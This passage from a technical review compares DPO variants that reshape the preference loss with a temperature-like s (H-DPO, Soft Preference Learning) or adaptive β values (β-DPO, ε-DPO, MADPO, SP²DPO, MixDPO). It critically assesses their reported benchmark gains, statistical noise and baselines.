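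On GSM8K, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the language model, the layer trained with this loss reached 81.59% accuracy, the same as greedy decoding, compared with 79.15% at a fixed T of 0.6 and 78.32% at T = 1. A simpler loss that treats only the chosen temperatures as preferred or rejected did equally well. The language model's weights were frozen, so the experiment shows that a temperature-scaled DPO loss can find a good temperature, but not what happens when the model itself adapts to one.

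Reinforcement learning offers more direct evidence for scaling. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) notes that OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code divides the scores by the sampling temperature when it computes log-probabilities. In an informal test without this scaling, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. But the scaling matters here because PPO, like GRPO, trains on its own samples, while DPO on fixed pairs does not.

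### Sharper policies with H-DPO

Omura and colleagues first tried a toy problem, fitting a single bell curve to a reference made of two bell curves with centers four units apart. Minimizing the KL divergence gave a wide curve that covered both peaks and the valley between them. With s = 0.6, the best fit moved onto one peak. They suggest that a language model may also write responses from the "valleys", where the reference gives little probability, and that a smaller s would prevent this. But a language model is far more flexible than a bell curve, so it could in principle cover several peaks without filling the valleys.

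In the main experiments, the supervised model behind Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral-7B, was trained on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's own settings, including β = 0.01, and three random seeds. The tests were GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming tasks), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). The table also gives the average entropy per token of responses sampled at T = 1.

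| s | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 31.9% | 59.9% | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 28.8% | 29.6% | 32.3% | 60.9% | 1.11 |
| 0.95 | 27.8% | 30.7% | 32.4% | 60.2% | 1.22 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 26.4% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 59.6% | 1.32 |
| 1.1 | – | – | – | – | 1.48 |
| 1.2 | – | – | – | – | 1.72 |

Entropy rose steadily with s, as the theory predicts. At s = 0.9 and s = 0.95, H-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all four tests, but the gains were small. On GSM8K, the 2.4-point gain at s = 0.9 was about the size of the standard errors, which were 1.8 points for DPO and 2.3 for H-DPO.

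The scores come from greedy or nearly greedy decoding, at T = 0 or 0.1, so a smaller s can't have helped just by making unlikely tokens rarer during sampling. But s can change which token ranks first at a given step, even though it doesn't change the ranking of complete responses. Differences in how far each run progressed could also explain part of the gain.

Omura and colleagues checked whether a smaller β would have the same effect by comparing s = 0.9 at β = 0.01 with ordinary DPO at β = 0.009. Both give the policy a weight of 0.009, so only the weight on the reference differs. Ordinary DPO with the smaller β did worse on all four tests, scoring 25.1% on GSM8K and 26.4% on HumanEval. If the difference is real, the benefit came from sharpening the reference, because the raters' preferences have the same weight at both optima. But cutting β from 0.01 to 0.009 shouldn't matter much, and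 it lowered ordinary DPO's HumanEval score by 2.4 points. This suggests that the runs vary by more than the reported errors.

Results from a second model, Llama-3.2-1B trained on HH-RLHF, gave weaker support. Lowering s from 1 to 0.9 raised its IFEval score from 22.6% to 23.7% but reduced its HumanEval score from 2.7% to 0.6%. Its scores on the other two tests changed by less than one percentage point. The model scored too low for most of these tests to be informative.

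On MMLU-Pro, raising the sampling temperature T also reduced accuracy less in models trained with a smaller s than in those trained with ordinary DPO, because the entropy of the smaller-s models stayed lower. At the same accuracy, however, the models with a smaller s had higher entropy. A small s combined with a high T can therefore give more varied answers than ordinary DPO at a lower T, without loss of accuracy on this test.

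Omura's team tested repeated sampling by generating 200 responses per problem and estimating the share of problems that the model would solve within k attempts. On GSM8K, a smaller s generally helped. Ordinary DPO did best at T = 0.5 for most values of k, while the model with s = 0.8 did best at T = 1 when k was large. The s = 0.8 model at its training temperature beat the ordinary model at a lowered temperature, which is the clearest evidence for building sharpness into training. On HumanEval, a small s made almost no difference at large k, and s = 1.1 gave the best results beyond 100 attempts.

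### Flatter policies with Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to restore variety, so they trained only with s of 1 or more. For their chat experiments, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and eight values of s from 1 to 11. That range includes s = 10, where the optimal policy would match the raters' proportions if the reference had no influence.

They measured quality by the win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard (a chat benchmark), the average score from a separately trained reward model, and the cross-entropy with the reference. They measured diversity by the distance between numerical representations of the responses' meaning and by an AI judge's ratings of how much the responses disagreed and how much their content varied. For all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, raising s gave a better tradeoff than raising the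 sampling temperature of a DPO model. Quality still fell as s grew, and they found that values of s between ordinary DPO and full proportional representation worked best. Responses did not become mostly nonsensical even at s = 11, whereas DPO's did at sampling temperatures above 1.5.

In the story test described earlier, s = 2 gave about as much variety as T = 1.4 with far fewer non-words. But fluent text can still be unreliable. One of the published answers at s = 2 supports its argument with a strangely worded quotation, with a page number, that may well be invented, and none of the diversity measures would detect this.

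The mathematics experiments followed Zephyr's recipe, but with β = 0.1 instead of 0.01, which substantially improved problem-solving. The table adds the models with s above 1 to the DPO results given earlier. The hard GSM8K problems are those on which Mistral-Instruct-7B needed more than 64 attempts.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO, T = 1 | DPO, T = 1.1 | s = 1.1 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
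| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

On hard GSM8K problems with 128 attempts, the model trained with s = 1.1 solved about 10 percentage points more than ordinary DPO and 4 points more than DPO at T = 1.1. It matched ordinary DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts, and that of DPO at T = 1.1 in 106, partly because it repeated itself less. Across problems of all levels, Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

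The size of these gains is uncertain. The hard problems were only part of a random sample of 200 from each dataset, and even with all 200, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The results also change abruptly with s. On hard GSM8K problems, s = 1.2 scored 15 points lower than s = 1.1 and also lower than ordinary DPO, yet it was the best setting on hard MATH problems. The tables don't show how much results vary across random seeds, so it is hard to tell a narrow optimum from variation between runs.

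Slocum and colleagues also plotted the best s for each problem against its difficulty and found that harder problems favored higher values. They compare this to searching with little information, when it is better to spread guesses widely. But the plot has a statistical problem. No model had s below 1, so random errors in picking the best value can only push the average above 1, and they would do so most for hard problems, where successes are rare.

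The calibration results are more consistent. On MMLU and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, ordinary DPO left the model less calibrated than the supervised model it started from. Raising s steadily reduced the calibration error, and the models soon became better calibrated than the supervised model, with similar accuracy. With s slightly above 1, they were also more accurate than the DPO model. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, also improved.

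The answers in this test are single letters, so raising T on the DPO model might improve calibration just as much without another training run. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature scaling works well for such answers, but their calibration comparison doesn't include a DPO model with an adjusted temperature. Training with s has the advantage of not needing labeled questions to choose T.

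### Why one paper lowers s and the other raises it

The two papers used similar models but asked different questions of them.

| | H-DPO | Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Values of s in the mathematics tests | 0.8 and above | 1, 1.1 and 1.2 |
| Single answers | T = 0 or 0.1 | T = 1 |
| Repeated sampling | Up to 200 responses, T varied | Up to 128 responses, T = 1 for s above 1 |
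| GSM8K problems | All levels together | Separated by difficulty |

The results agree for single answers. Soft Preference Learning did worse than DPO with one attempt, and s = 1.1 lowered the success rate on easy GSM8K problems from 34% to 24%. A flatter policy puts less probability on its best guess, which hurts performance when only one guess counts. The gain from s = 1.1 on HumanEval with many attempts is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' case for variety, since several different solutions to a programming problem can pass the tests.

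With repeated sampling on GSM8K, Omura and colleagues gained from a smaller s, while Slocum and colleagues gained from a larger one. Problem difficulty explains part of this disagreement. A larger s helped only on hard problems. On medium ones, ordinary DPO, the sharpest policy tested, did best even with 128 attempts. Omura's team averaged over all difficulty levels, so their average could have hidden gains on hard problems.

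The starting points also differed. Omura's DPO model worked best at T = 0.5, so it was too spread out at T = 1. Theory predicts the opposite, because its β was ten times smaller, which should make the optimal policy much sharper. The model's entropy of 1.32 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 27%, which suggests that training stopped well short of that optimum. The best s may therefore depend as much on how far training has gone as on the task. Slocum's team did not try s or T below 1 in these tests, so a sharper policy might have done better on their easy and medium problems.

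Evidence from programming agents supports a larger s when a developer can check many attempts. Yu and colleagues trained models of up to 106 billion parameters to use tools to fix bugs over many steps. They labeled a whole sequence of steps as preferred if its final code passed the tests. Suppose the reference is nine times as likely to write one correct fix as another. Ordinary DPO keeps that ratio because both fixes have the same reward. Setting s = 2 reduces it to three.

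Their models solved more problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, than models trained with DPO when both could make many attempts. The 30-billion-parameter version ranked first among open-weight models on one form of the benchmark when the paper appeared. This ranking also depended on a separate system for choosing the best attempt, so it doesn't measure the effect of s alone.

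Pan and colleagues found that gains in diversity don't carry over reliably to other models. They trained two Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback and compared their responses on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. Soft Preference Learning produced more diverse responses than the standard method in most cases, but on Llama-3.1-8B its responses were the least diverse of all the methods tested. On both Llama models, it also made response quality worse than before training. Their own method with s = 1.4 improved diversity over the standard method on all four models. Its loss has the same form as Soft Preference Learning's, so the difference between their results must come from the coefficients or from variation between runs.

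Omura and colleagues suggest a way to choose s without training many models. A developer first trains with ordinary DPO and tests the result at several sampling temperatures. If performance improves when T drops slightly below 1, an s of 0.9 or 0.95 is worth trying. If performance gets worse, an s of about 1.1 is worth trying instead. This is only a rough guide, because whole-response and token-by-token temperatures sometimes have opposite effects, as they do for refusals in the story example.

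H-DPO and Soft Preference Learning both apply the same s to every prompt and every token, so even a well-chosen s is a compromise between prompts. When Dhuliawala and colleagues had their added layer set the temperature between 0 and 1, it chose low values for mathematics, high values for creative stories and mostly intermediate ones for general requests. In stories where every sentence had to begin with "Ab", a version that set a temperature for each token averaged 0.21 on the first token of a sentence and 0.55 on the rest. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that individual questions also differ, since some favor nearly deterministic answers and others benefit from exploration.

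## Varying β across batches, pairs and tokens

Standard DPO applies one β to the whole dataset, which typically includes pairs in which one response is plainly better, pairs that raters could have labeled either way, and mislabeled pairs. Several methods published since 2024 give these pairs different values of β, on the grounds that no single value suits them all. They differ in which pairs get the larger β, partly because β has two effects on each pair.

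### What β does to a single pair

A pair's effect on the model's update is proportional to the slope of its loss, β × σ(−βΔ). The table gives this slope for a pair the model already separates by a wide margin, one it hasn't learned yet, and one it ranks in the opposite order to its label. The last column gives the margin at which training would settle if 80% of the labels for a pair agreed.

| β | Slope at Δ = 30 | Slope at Δ = 0 | Slope at Δ = −30 | Final margin, 80% agreement |
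|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0091 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0047 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 13.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 6.9 |

Raising β increases a pair's gradient until βΔ reaches about 1.28, where the model predicts the label with 78% confidence. Beyond that point, raising β decreases the gradient. The final margin always shrinks as β rises. A "stronger update" can therefore mean a larger next step or a larger final margin, and for a pair the model hasn't learned yet, the first requires a higher β and the second a lower one.

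Changing a pair's β also differs from reweighting the pair. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the slope by 2 at Δ = 0 but by 0.1 at Δ = 30. He and colleagues prove that fixed weights with a common β can't reproduce the gradients of per-pair values unless those values are all equal. AdamW doesn't remove the difference, because it compensates only for changes of scale that all pairs share.

### β-DPO: a new β for each batch

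In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first compared two versions of HH-RLHF. The "low gap" version kept the original pairs. The "high gap" version replaced each rejected response with one from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small model whose answers were usually much worse. For Pythia-1.4B trained on the low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%, whereas a larger β helped on the high-gap pairs.

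Their method therefore raises β when the pairs in a batch look easy. It measures this with the implicit reward difference, M = β₀Δ, where β₀ is the base value, usually 0.1. With M̄ as the batch average, the rule is

β_batch = [1 + k(M̄ − M₀)] × β₀

The constant k sets how strongly β responds. M₀ is a running average of M̄, and each batch moves it a tenth of the way towards the new value. Before computing β, the algorithm discards a fifth of the batch. It samples which pairs to keep, with weights given by a bell curve centered on M₀, so pairs with unusually high or low M are the most likely to be discarded.

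Suppose β₀ = 0.1, k = 0.6 and M₀ = 0.4, and a batch has five pairs with margins of 40, 15, 10, 5 and 0. Their values of M are 4, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 1.4, so M₀ moves to 0.5. If the running standard deviation is about 1, the first pair is 3.5 standard deviations above M₀, and the filter almost always drops it. The other four average 0.75, which gives

β_batch = [1 + 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.5)] × 0.1 = 0.115

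Without the filter, β would have been 0.154. All four remaining pairs train at 0.115, although the same formula would give 0.07 for the last pair alone.

Wu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's reply to the dataset's chosen reply. For Pythia-2.8B, the win rate was 51.5% with ordinary DPO, 55.2% with varying β alone, 53.4% with the filter alone and 57.1% with both. For the 410-million-parameter version, the filter raised the win rate more than varying β did.

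The same formula did worse than ordinary DPO when applied to each pair separately. With 40% high-gap pairs in the data, ordinary DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch version 34.9% and the per-pair version 16.8%. One likely reason is that β becomes negative when M is more than 1/k below M₀, and a negative β trains the model to prefer the rejected response. *Margin Adaptive DPO* raises this objection to the batch rule, but a single pair is much more likely to be that far below average than a batch of 64.

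Averaging also limits how much the batch rule can change β. If M has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, averages over 64 random pairs have a standard deviation of 1/8, and at k = 0.6 the resulting β varies by only about 8%. Changes this small seem unlikely to have raised the win rate by almost four points, and random variation between runs could explain some of the gain. When Wu and colleagues fixed M₀ at 5, 7 and 10 instead of updating it, the win rates were 55.6%, 53.2% and 56.8%. This erratic pattern suggests noise of a few points.

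On Reddit summaries, ordinary DPO's win rate fell to 25% as the sampling temperature T rose from 0 to 1, while β-DPO's was still 54% at T = 1. Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO fairly insensitive to T on the same task, so the DPO baseline in this comparison may have been unusually sensitive.

### ε-DPO: trying a slightly higher and lower β

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which chooses β separately for each pair by estimating how a slightly different β would have changed the model. It compares the current β with β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε), where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

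Training two extra models would be too expensive, so they estimate them from token scores that DPO computes anyway. The estimate for the lower β is (1 + ε) times the policy's scores minus ε times the reference's. For the higher β it is (1 − ε) times the policy's scores plus ε times the reference's. The method then checks how the policy's log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one change:

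- If the log-odds fall steadily as β rises, the pair trains at the lower β.
- If they rise steadily, the pair trains at the higher β.
- Otherwise β stays the same.

The average of the values used in a batch becomes the starting β for the next batch.

For one-token answers, the test depends only on the sign of the margin. Suppose the policy's log-odds are 3 and the reference's are 1, so the margin is 2, and ε = 0.01. The estimated log-odds are 1 + 1.01 × 2 = 3.02 at the lower β and 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98 at the higher β, so the pair gets the lower β. If the margin were −2, the pair would get the higher β.

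For longer responses and small ε, the test amounts to comparing Δ with D_w − D_l, where D is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, summed over a response's tokens. The pair gets the lower β if Δ is larger than this difference, and the higher β if Δ is smaller. A long chosen response tends to have a large D, so length can raise a pair's β regardless of quality. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the chosen response gives several suggestions for sore gums, while the rejected one is a short introduction with no advice. The pair gets the higher β even though its margin is strongly positive.

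At ε = 0.01, pairs in the same batch differ in β by only about 2%, but the starting value can drift much further over training. If 70% of pairs choose the lower β and 30% the higher one, β falls by 0.4% per step. One pass through 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 470 steps, which would reduce β from 0.01 to 0.0016. The benefit could come from this decline as much as from treating pairs differently. A run that gave every pair the batch's average β would separate the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report one.

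They trained two instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback prompts, starting from β = 0.01. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard. SimPO is a popular DPO variant that doesn't use a reference model.

| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 16.3% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
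| SimPO | 32.1% | 21.0% | 44.7% | 33.8% |
| ε-DPO | 35.6% | 17.2% | 46.4% | 36.7% |

The gain on Mistral was nearly nine points on one benchmark but less than one on the other. Lee and colleagues took the DPO and SimPO scores from the SimPO paper, but for ε-DPO they searched over four learning rates and three values of ε.

### MADPO: weights from a reward model

*Margin Adaptive DPO* keeps β fixed and changes the weight of each pair. The method, MADPO, first trains a separate reward model on the preference data. Let h be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. A coefficient c depends on the size of h:

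c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + [(c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min)] × exp(η(|h| − h₀)))

It is close to c_max for near-ties, exactly 1 at the threshold h₀, and close to c_min for very clear pairs. The constant η sets how sharp the transition is. The loss for a pair is w × (−log σ(βΔ)), with

w = σ(c × h) / σ(h) if h > −h₀, and w = 1 otherwise

Take c_max = 4, c_min = 0.5, h₀ = 7 and η = 1.

| Reward difference h | What the reward model implies | Weight w |
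|---|---|---|
| 10 | the label is clearly right | 0.995 |
| 1 | the label is probably right | 1.34 |
| −1 | the label is probably wrong | 0.07 |
| −10 | the label is clearly wrong | 1 |

MADPO most affects pairs whose label mildly contradicts the reward model, nearly removing them from training. If raters split 73–27 on a pair, h is about 1 and c about 3.95. With the new weights, the optimal policy treats the split as 98–2. MADPO thus exaggerates modest majorities, and a small β then exaggerates them further.

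The damping of clear pairs is much weaker, because the weight can't fall below one half when the reward model agrees with the label. Beyond the threshold, the weighting lowers the target for βΔ by at most log 2, or 0.69, which makes little difference to a target of 10. The paper's formula for the optimum, βΔ = c × h, which would imply much stronger damping, doesn't hold for these pairs, because labels that contradict the reward model get w = 1 there. Without this exception, such labels would get enormous weights. In a stress test that reversed the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all of them clear cases, gradients exploded without the exception and stayed stable with it.

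The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting models' summaries of 1,000 posts, generated at T = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It judged each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The table gives the range of MADPO's net win rates (wins minus losses) over the five temperatures.

| Opponent | Lowest net win rate | Highest net win rate |
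|---|---|---|
| IPO | +64.8% | +68.0% |
| DPO | +30.9% | +35.0% |
| β-DPO | +2.2% | +11.3% |

The lead over β-DPO was about 5 points at most temperatures and peaked at T = 1. With 1,000 posts, a net win rate has a standard error of up to 3 points, so the smaller leads are uncertain. The lead over DPO was far too large to be sampling noise and hardly varied with T.

Tests using only half of the method agree with the calculation above. Against the untrained model, DPO had net win rates of 42% to 45%, damping alone 48% to 52%, and amplification alone 80% to 83%. At T = 0, full MADPO beat the amplification-only version by 5.2 points, and at higher temperatures the two were about equal.

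The paper attributes the gain to learning more aggressively from close pairs. Removing doubtful labels could also explain the gain, since the amplification half does both. A simple test would be to drop every pair whose label contradicts the reward model and then train with ordinary DPO.

### Learned, judged and random scales

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let training choose a scale u for each pair. In the DPO version, the loss is

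L = −u log σ(Δ/u) + ρu

where 1/u plays the role of β and the constant ρ controls how readily u grows. At each step, the algorithm finds the u that minimizes this loss within fixed bounds and then updates the policy. The slope with respect to the margin is σ(−Δ/u), which starts at 1/2 for every pair, as in Kruzhilov's centered loss. Changing the scale therefore doesn't change the size of the first step.

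In theory, pairs with divided labels get the smallest u and nearly unanimous pairs get the largest. With bounds of 0.1 and 5, a 60–40 split would give a margin of 0.04 and a 95–5 split a margin of 14.7. But when each pair has a single label, the best u depends only on the size of Δ, not its sign. A pair that the model confidently ranks the wrong way therefore gets the same large u as one it ranks correctly with equal confidence.

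The learned scales were still informative. On Reddit summaries, their average rose with the confidence raters had recorded. On dialogue, a version with a slightly different penalty on u raised Llama-2-7B's win rate against its supervised starting point from 53.4% to 56.0%, with Claude 2 as the judge.

SP²DPO, from He and colleagues, sets each β before training. Three language models, each with three prompts, rate how large the difference between the two responses is and how confident they are that the label is right. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and

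β = 0.03 + 0.27 × magnitude × confidence

A serious factual error rated 0.9 and 0.9 gets β = 0.25, while a doubtful difference in style rated 0.2 and 0.5 gets β = 0.057. The full procedure takes about 540,000 model calls for the 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs.

He et al. included a useful control that assigns β at random between 0.03 and 0.3. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

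| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best of three β | 7.5% | 41.1% | 34.8% |
| Random β per pair | 6.0% | 39.4% | 32.0% |
| SP²DPO, all nine ratings | 6.8% | 41.0% | 34.2% |
| SP²DPO, best configuration | 7.6% | 42.2% | 34.2% |

The judged values beat random ones on all three models, but the full procedure never beat ordinary DPO with a tuned β. The best configurations beat tuned DPO on two models, by at most 1.1 points, but on a fourth model, Mistral-7B, the best one scored 1.3 points lower. He and colleagues picked the best configurations by their scores on the same benchmark, so even the small gains may be partly luck. The random control is also imperfect, because its average β may differ from that of the judged values. Shuffling the judged values among the pairs would be a cleaner test because it would keep the average the same.

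Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, don't assign a β to each pair at all. They treat it as a random quantity with a distribution that training learns, and they average the predicted preference over that distribution:

L = −log( average of σ(βΔ) over β )

Averaging the preference probability over different values of β flattens the tails of the preference curve. If β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, the slope of the loss for a pair at Δ = −50, which may be mislabeled, is 0.015, compared with 0.099 at a fixed β of 0.1. At Δ = 50 it is 0.0023 instead of 0.0007, so clear pairs continue to affect the model for longer.

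Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points for Pythia-2.8B over DPO at β = 0.1. On PRISM, a dataset with raters from many backgrounds, the method also raised the average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses across demographic groups. They interpret this as better preservation of the groups' preferences, but a larger gap isn't necessarily more faithful. If 60% of a group prefers one answer, a policy that matches the group has a log-odds gap of 0.41, and a larger gap overstates the majority.

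### Scaling tokens and shifting the margin

The margin of a response pair is a sum over tokens, so β can also vary within a response. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, set β to zero for very common tokens. They mask any token that makes up more than 0.2% of all tokens in 4,000 training pairs, such as "the", "of", commas and formatting marks. Masked tokens no longer count towards the margin, but they remain in the context for later tokens.

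In HH-RLHF, 69 token types accounted for 55% of all response tokens and 86% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. To test whether these frequent tokens indicate which response people prefer, Saini and colleagues scored edited responses with an existing reward model. Its rankings matched the human labels 67.8% of the time for full responses, 61.4% without the frequent tokens and 51.7% with only the frequent tokens. Deleting the same number of random tokens instead lowered the match rate to 56.7%.

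With the mask, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.7% to 52.8%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 52.1% to 53.4%. Part of the gain may again come from scale. If the masked tokens contributed half of a pair's margin, removing them would halve βΔ and increase the slope for the remaining tokens. The mask also removes DPO's only direct restraint on how the model uses common words.

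Shifting the margin is an alternative to scaling it. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell subtract a number δ inside the loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ − δ)

The offset grows with the difference between the two responses' quality scores. A pair with offset δ needs a margin δ/β larger than an ordinary pair to reach the same loss. At β = 0.1, an offset of 2 adds 20 to the required margin. The offset doesn't change the shape of the preference curve, and the slope never exceeds β.

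### How the methods compare

The gains below come from different models, judges and benchmarks, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Method | Signal | Level | Extra cost | Reported gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | average implicit reward difference | batch | almost none | 5.6 points on HH-RLHF (Pythia-2.8B) |
| ε-DPO | effect of a slightly different β | pair | almost none | 6.1 and 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
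| MADPO | reward model's difference | pair | a reward model | net win rate of 31% to 35% on summaries |
| Adaptive preference scaling | size of the current margin | pair | a few numerical steps per pair | 2.6 points on dialogue |
| SP²DPO | language models' ratings | pair | nine model calls per pair | −1.3 to 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| MixDPO | spread of β that best fits the labels | dataset | averaging over β | 11.2 points (Pythia-2.8B) |
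| Frequent-token mask | token counts | token | one count before training | 3.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| DPO with an offset | difference in quality scores | pair | quality scores | largest with few pairs |

### Opposite treatment of the same pairs

When one response in a pair is clearly better than the other, β-DPO raises β, because Wu and colleagues argue that such pairs teach the model little and encourage overfitting. Adaptive preference scaling lowers β for these pairs, because Hong and colleagues argue that a strong preference should correspond to a large difference in reward.

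Wu and colleagues' argument is stronger for DPO. At a margin of 30, the policy's odds of the chosen response are already ten trillion times the reference's, so there is little to gain from more separation. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 there cuts the slope by 90%, which effectively slows further separation. Hong and colleagues' argument fits a separate reward model better, because later reinforcement learning depends on how far apart that model's scores are.

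SP²DPO also gives clear pairs a larger β, but does so to make them count for more. This works early in training, when margins are near zero. If training ran to convergence, the effect would reverse. With 95% agreement among labels, the pair with the factual error (β = 0.25) would end with a margin of 12, and the pair that differs in style (β = 0.057) with a margin of 52.

The methods also treat close pairs differently. β-DPO and MADPO are designed to learn more from them, while adaptive preference scaling keeps their rewards close together. Either approach can be right, depending on why the pair is close. Two long solutions may differ in a single wrong digit, which is the kind of hard example that helped in Jin and colleagues' experiments. But readers may disagree about which of two poems is better, and pushing the poems' rewards apart then overstates the majority preference.

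A margin can't distinguish these cases. SP²DPO's two ratings could, but its formula multiplies them, so a small difference that the judges are certain about (0.2 × 1) gets the same β as a large one that they doubt (1 × 0.2).

The methods conflict most directly on pairs that the model ranks against the label. Lee and colleagues note that their method tends to do the opposite of β-DPO, raising β for pairs with small or negative margins. They argue that these pairs confuse the model and need a stronger signal. Wu and colleagues see very negative margins as possible labeling errors. If a label is wrong, doubling β also doubles its pull, as the first table in this section shows.

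Lee and colleagues' examples show why the implicit reward can't determine whether a label is wrong. In one correctly labeled pair, the chosen response attempted a baguette recipe and the rejected one referred to a guide it never provided, yet the margin was strongly negative. Another pair had the largest margin in its group, but the chosen response gave only links when the user had asked about a singer's life, so the label may well have been wrong. A signal from outside the policy, such as a reward model or human confidence ratings, is a better basis for judging a label wrong. MADPO's reward model is only partly independent, because it learns from the same labels.

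### What the gains show

Because β also affects step size, a fair comparison would retune the learning rate for ordinary DPO as well. None of the papers on β-DPO, ε-DPO, MADPO, SP²DPO and MixDPO reports rerunning its DPO baseline at several learning rates. Four used the same learning rate for DPO and the new method, which removes one difference between the runs, but a rate that suits one method may not suit the other.

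With β fixed at 0.1, MADPO's net win rate against the untrained model rose from 39% to 59% as c_max went from 2 to 6, and the best tuned versions passed 80%. Since more aggressive training kept helping, the DPO baseline may not have trained far enough. The search for DPO covered β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with one learning rate and one pass through the data.

Scores for the same baseline can also differ more between papers than scores for different methods differ within one paper. Wu and colleagues report a length-adjusted win rate on Mistral-7B of 21.0% for DPO and 23.6% for β-DPO. Lee and colleagues quote 26.8% for DPO in nominally the same setting, which is higher than either. On raw win rate, β-DPO was slightly worse than DPO for this model, at 20.4% against 21.6%.

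In their most informative experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on HH-RLHF at four values of β and plotted win rate at T = 1 against KL divergence from the reference policy. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO, and a higher win rate at the same divergence than a method that periodically replaces the reference policy. All runs used one learning rate, but step size affects a comparison at equal divergence less than it affects a single win rate.

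The papers on β-DPO, ε-DPO and MADPO measure neither calibration nor entropy, so their win rates can't show whether varying β reduces DPO's overconfidence. A sharper policy could even produce a steady win rate across sampling temperatures.

In theory, raising β for clear pairs should limit the most extreme margins, but lowering it for close pairs should exaggerate small majorities, which is where preference collapse misrepresents people most. Adaptive preference scaling instead understates small majorities. With the bounds above and a neutral reference, it turns a 60–40 split into 51–49. None of these methods weights entropy separately, so lowering β for a pair also sharpens the optimal policy for that pair.
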